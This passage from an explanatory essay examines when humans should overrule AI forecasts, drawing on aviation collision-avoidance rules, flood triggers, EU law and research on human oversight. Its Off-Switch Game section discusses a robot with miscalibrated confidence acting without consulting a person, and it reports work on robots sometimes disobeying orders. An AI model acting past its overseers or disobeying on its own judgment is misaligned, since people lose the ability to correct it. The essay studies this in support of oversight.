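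In the four failures, doctors overruled the AI too often. Campagner and colleagues' own counts show that, in all four studies, doctors who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer more than twice as often as they switched, and they were usually wrong when they kept it. This conflicts with the paper's description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it.

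### When both make the same mistakes

People can't correct a machine's mistakes if they make the same ones. If the official and the system both rely on the same faulty river gauge, they will agree on the wrong answer, and neither of Campagner and colleagues' conditions will apply. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) likewise identify how much information an AI adds to what the person already knows as one of the two main factors that determine whether it helps.

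Averaging shows how quickly the gain disappears. Suppose two forecasters are equally accurate, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts halves the mean squared error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.22, the error falls by 39%, and if the correlation is 0.96, it falls by only 2%. (Averaging made things worse in the flood example because the official's hunch wasn't a second forecast of equal quality.)

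I chose those two correlations because Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found them between people's errors and a language model's. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of the results of social-science experiments and 0.96 for ForecastBench questions. I would treat the second figure with caution, because the human forecasts in their ForecastBench data had a mean squared error of 0.514. That is about twice what someone would get by always saying 50%, and people have done far better elsewhere on the same benchmark. A fault in the data could have produced both the high error and the near-perfect correlation.

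Their theory doesn't depend on that number. If the official knew exactly how the system's forecasts relate to the truth, he could benefit from any new information in them, even if he and the system made similar mistakes. Usually he doesn't know this, especially with a new model or an unusual question. Byun and Wilder asked when he can be sure of gaining without that knowledge. If his errors and the system's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, he only needs to be confident that the system's forecasts have some minimum connection with the truth. If their errors tend to go the same way, the system has to be good enough, and his own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the mistakes they share, and by then he is close to just handing the question over to the system.

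Byun and Wilder also tried changing the model's instructions to make its mistakes less like people's. Asking it to argue against the conventional view worked best. On the social-science predictions, this changed the correlation between the model's errors and people's from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own predictions became less accurate, but combining them with the human ones reduced the error by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary instructions. As in the hiring game, the adviser that was less accurate alone was more helpful. The gains are small, though, and this was the only attempt that made the correlation negative.

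People's errors may become more like the machine's as they use AI for their own research. If the official asks a chatbot about the river before he makes his estimate, and the hydrologist brought in to settle the disagreement asks the same chatbot, the town could have three forecasts based on the same mistake. Both people can easily guard against this by writing down their estimates, and the facts behind them, before they consult any AI.

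## Who should have the last word?

Even after the official and the system have shared all their information, the official may want people to stay when the system recommends evacuating. Most people would say the human should always be able to overrule the machine. Whether this leads to better decisions depends on how often each of them is wrong and how much harm their mistakes do.

### Asking before acting

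*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. It aims to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is.

To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

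If she chooses wrongly at a rate e, she sometimes blocks a good action or allows a bad one:

Value of asking = 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e

Asking is better than acting at once, which is worth 2, as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. If the action is 95% likely to be good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, where e is her error rate, so asking is better only if she errs less than 5% of the time.

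| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Ask someone who errs 3% of the time | Ask someone who errs 20% of the time | Ask someone who errs 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.7 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 5 |

In both rows, the human veto is worth having if the person errs less often than the robot would by going ahead. This rule holds only when the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If a bad action did 100 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that was 95% sure should still ask anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. People who are much less reliable than a machine can therefore be worth consulting if they might prevent a disaster.

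Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting without her, however confident the robot is. Her decision gives the robot information that a switch going off at random would not, because she would stop the robot only if the action were bad for her. Their example of someone who shouldn't have a veto is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

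The robot's uncertainty in this model is about what the person wants, whereas the flood system's is about what the river will do. The argument also applies to the flood system because, as the paper points out, a person may also know an important fact that the robot lacks. In the flood example, the raised embankment would be such a fact.

A more serious difficulty is that the robot's confidence may be mistaken. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's estimate as a subjective belief, and the calculation doesn't check whether that belief is accurate. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and the robot is 95% sure that each of its actions is good when only 60% are. It won't consult a person who errs 20% of the time, because it expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from asking. Acting is actually worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 4.

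I think it's better to base the robot's freedom to act on its record in similar cases, scored by somebody else, than on its confidence in the current one. Making the robot uncertain about everything wouldn't solve the problem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants from her orders. If the robot's model includes the kinds of things she cares about, it can serve her better by sometimes disobeying than by always following orders. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of those things disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

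The widower who wants to stay at home shows how the first mistake could happen. A system that models only deaths and property damage will treat his choice as an error. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch this. The robot obeys all of its first few orders and checks how many it would have followed by its own reasoning. A single order is normally easy to explain, so if the robot can't explain many of them, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience for now.

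### When the machine comes first

Aviation has a rule that puts a machine's instructions ahead of a human expert's. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, called TCAS or ACAS, which picks up signals from nearby aircraft. If another aircraft is about to come too close, the system issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane bound for Brussels were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators, one controller in Zurich was handling both planes and a third from two workstations while his colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but couldn't get through.

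Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's pilot descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The Tupolev kept descending and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

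The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. They had taken a course on the system, but their simulators weren't equipped for practising with it. The BFU also blamed international rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory.

Eight weeks later the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, wrote to governments about the problem. In its letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), ICAO pointed out that its training guidance had told pilots since 1997 to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. ICAO asked governments to make sure that national and company manuals gave the same instruction.

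The present European rule is much clearer. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. While the pilot is responding, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

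Several features of the task justify this. An advisory comes only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are due to be closest, which leaves no time to discuss it. The controller may not know about the advisory. At Überlingen, he didn't hear the Boeing's crew report that they were descending, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

The two aircraft's systems also coordinate their advisories so that one climbs and the other descends. A pilot who improvises can therefore spoil the other pilot's correct response. ICAO warns that ignoring an advisory can leave the other aircraft with less protection than if the pilot's own aircraft had no system, because the coordination limits the manoeuvres the other system can choose.

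People have little reason to disagree about goals here, since everybody on both aircraft wants to avoid a collision. A false alarm usually means a change of height and a few minutes of extra work. The collision-avoidance system also has a narrow job, and engineers know many of its limits. For example, it issues no advisories below about 1,000 feet, and warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take precedence over its advisories.

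Even with a clear rule, pilots often don't comply. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), a study by the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, used radar recordings from the busiest part of Europe's airspace. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, reports that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. The study also counted less serious failures, in which pilots climbed or descended too slowly. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol conceded that the study could not directly show whether flying had become less safe.

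In a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that a much lower share of advisories, 15%, was not followed. The most common reason, in 45% of these cases, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft. This is often a poor reason to ignore an advisory, although it sounds like Meehl's broken leg. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that set off the advisory, and that judging by eye is especially unreliable at night. The Tupolev's navigator, for example, misjudged the Boeing's path, thinking it would pass beneath them.

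The case for giving the machine precedence is much weaker in the river town. The official has hours to decide, he may have seen the embankment himself, and a false alarm costs 1 million. People in the district also disagree about what matters. But the town could still learn from Überlingen to decide before an emergency whose instruction takes precedence, and to put the same rule in everybody's manual.

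### Agreeing on a trigger

The town could also agree in advance on a forecast level that will start an evacuation without a fresh decision. Aid agencies use pre-agreed triggers like this in what they call anticipatory action. Donors set money aside, and everyone agrees on how to spend it and what forecast will release it.

The United Nations and its partners had such a plan for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020. Agencies would get ready if a ten-day forecast gave more than a 50% chance that the river would stay for three days at a flow it reaches about once in five years. They would act if a five-day forecast then predicted water at least 85 centimetres above the official danger level.

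The forecasts met both conditions that July. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared recipients with similar households that had received nothing. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were eating better and had lost fewer possessions. The comparison shows that the money helped, but not how much of the benefit came from sending it before the flood rather than after.

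If the flood hadn't come, the payments would have cost about $1.2 million, but poor families would still have had the money. For that reason alone, the agencies could have accepted a trigger well below 50%. But a fund that pays out on a false alarm may be empty when the next flood arrives, which is a good reason to wait for a stronger forecast. The two stages helped because getting ready is cheap and the agencies could stop there if the later forecast was reassuring.

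Based on the earlier costs, the river town's trigger would be a 10% chance of flooding. The council could argue about that number in spring, when nobody knows who will have to leave home or which official will get the blame. A trigger also makes it harder for the official to keep rewording his question on the night until the system gives the answer he wants.

Triggers do have weaknesses. One set at 10% treats forecasts of 9.9% and 10.1% as completely different, and it may stop making sense if the town buys a system that is calibrated differently. It also prevents the official from acting on private information unless the council allows exceptions. The council could list a few facts that would suspend the trigger, such as a broken gauge or recent work on the embankment, and require the official to show that one applies.

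Juliette Kayyem, the former homeland security official, might object to letting a forecast start an evacuation. At a June 2026 discussion reported by Harvard Kennedy School, she said she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision". After that, she wants a human to use their judgement and take responsibility before anyone carries out a decision with serious consequences. She compared this with keeping people in control of autonomous weapons.

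Her position suits most disasters, in which managers have time to think and must choose between the needs of different people. It would be dangerous for a pilot with 30 seconds to avoid a collision if it meant stopping to reconsider the system's instruction. With a pre-agreed trigger, people still make the judgement, but months earlier. I think a trigger can meet her concern if the council members who chose it also accept responsibility for false alarms and missed floods. To satisfy her fully, the town could have the trigger start the preparations and leave the final order to the official.

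### What European law requires

Kayyem's rule assumes that we can tell the prediction from the decision. A German credit case shows how hard this can be.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. All three exceptions require safeguards for the person, and for contracts and consent these include the right to have a human look at the decision.

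SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that it just supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

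The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, and the woman couldn't get an explanation from the lender, which didn't know. So under European law a forecast can count as a decision if the people who receive it nearly always follow it. This probably doesn't affect the river forecast, because it isn't about a particular person. It could matter if the town used a system to score each resident's need for rescue.

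By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets credit or a university place, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, so a person doesn't have to approve every output. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

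These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Can people do what the law expects?

Both laws assume that a person who can overrule a system will catch its mistakes. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this is usually false. He examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that officials were free to disagree with the machine, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Few cited any evidence that oversight works.

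Restricting decisions made solely by machines is the easiest approach to evade, because an agency can have an employee click "approve" on everything. Telling officials they are free to disagree does little good if they disagree in the wrong cases, as most of the bail judges did. Green cites a study in which London police officers checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were.

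"Meaningful" oversight is supposed to fix this by giving people explanations and warning them not to rely on the machine. Green finds that explanations often make people trust wrong answers more, and training reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it. In his view, the basic problem is that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

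European guidance suggests that if people almost always agree with an algorithm, its decisions may count as solely automated. The SCHUFA judgment supports a similar reading. An agency therefore has an incentive to encourage its staff to override the system more often, whether or not they have good reasons.

Green's second criticism is that oversight shifts blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who bought the system had far more power to prevent such mistakes than the investigators did, because even a careful investigator would accept many wrong matches. Suppose the system produces 100 matches, of which four are right, and she accepts all four and rejects 90% of the rest. She will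 still accept about ten wrong matches, so roughly 70% of the people she pursues will be innocent.

Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should publish its reasons and evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the algorithm's use through a democratic process. If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent human corrections, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

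People are sometimes good overseers. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania, which found that staff caught many of its errors. The doctors reading spinal X-rays and the forecasters at the National Hurricane Center also had skill to add. These cases limit Green's first criticism but don't refute it, and they support his demand that each agency test its own arrangements.

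Another reply to Green is that if people usually make an algorithm's predictions worse, as his evidence suggests, the most accurate policy might be to let it decide alone. Green rejects this, partly because he thinks government decisions should respond to each person's circumstances. But then oversight has a purpose besides accuracy. Somebody must be able to listen to the widower, and an official can do that well even if he predicts floods badly. Laws would be clearer if they stated which of these jobs the human is supposed to do.

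Public approval also can't replace a person on duty the night of a flood, because a council could spend a year examining the flood system and still not know that a gauge would break in November. As for blame, the aviation rules show that a law can divide responsibility more carefully. They relieve the controller of a duty he can't perform during an advisory, while UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision. The pilot can't blame the machine for everything, but he knows in advance what he is responsible for.

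### Rules for overriding

If the town lets the official overrule the system, it can set conditions, such as written reasons and a supervisor's approval, which some American agencies already require. Green lists both among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so the case for such rules is based more on reasoning than on evidence.

Asking for written reasons takes the least effort. The form should separate disagreement about the forecast from disagreement about what to do. It could ask the official for his own probability and the fact behind it, and then for any drawback he thinks the recommendation leaves out. If he writes "5%, because workmen raised the embankment", someone can give the system that fact and ask for a new forecast. If he writes "20%, but moving the nursing home is too dangerous", the forecast can stand and the council can reconsider its threshold. People can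 always think of a reason, so "professional judgement" alone should not be enough.

Scoring overrides deals with this by checking whether the reasons for them were good. Suppose the official has lowered a 20% forecast to 5% on 20 separate occasions. The river should have flooded about four times if the system was right and about once if he was. One flood or none would favour him, because that would happen only about 7% of the time if the system's forecasts were correct. Unlike a court that has detained defendants, the town can score these cases fairly, because the official's decision doesn't affect whether the river floods.

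One town might need decades to collect 20 such cases, so neighbouring towns would have to pool their records. Scores should cover only the official's probabilities, because a dry night can't show whether he was right to keep people at home for the sake of the nursing home.

Second review works sooner, because it can stop a bad override before it does harm. The reviewer should make her own estimate before she learns what the official and the system concluded, just as the tie-breakers judged cases without seeing the AI's advice. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion can also improve results. A supervisor who only signs the official's form adds much less.

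Review can also discourage good overrides. If an official has to fill in a form and phone his boss to disagree with the system, but can agree with one click, he will agree when he is tired. He will also expect less blame for a bad outcome if he followed the system. The town could reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of the cases in which he agreed and asking him to justify those too.

Time limits matter most when the danger is close. If an evacuation takes four hours and the river will peak at 2 a.m., a decision after 10 p.m. is too late. The town could rule that the evacuation begins at 9 p.m. unless the official has recorded an override by then. That leaves him the last word, but he can't overrule the system by failing to decide. The British law of 2024 sets a similar default by requiring the budget forecasters to produce an assessment even if the Treasury hasn't requested one.

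An override should expire too. The official's reason for rejecting the 6 p.m. forecast may no longer hold when a new rain measurement arrives at eight. He should therefore have to renew his decision with each new forecast that crosses the threshold. Aviation limits the machine's authority in the same way. Once the collision-avoidance system signals that the aircraft are clear of the conflict, the pilot must promptly return to following the air traffic controller's instructions.
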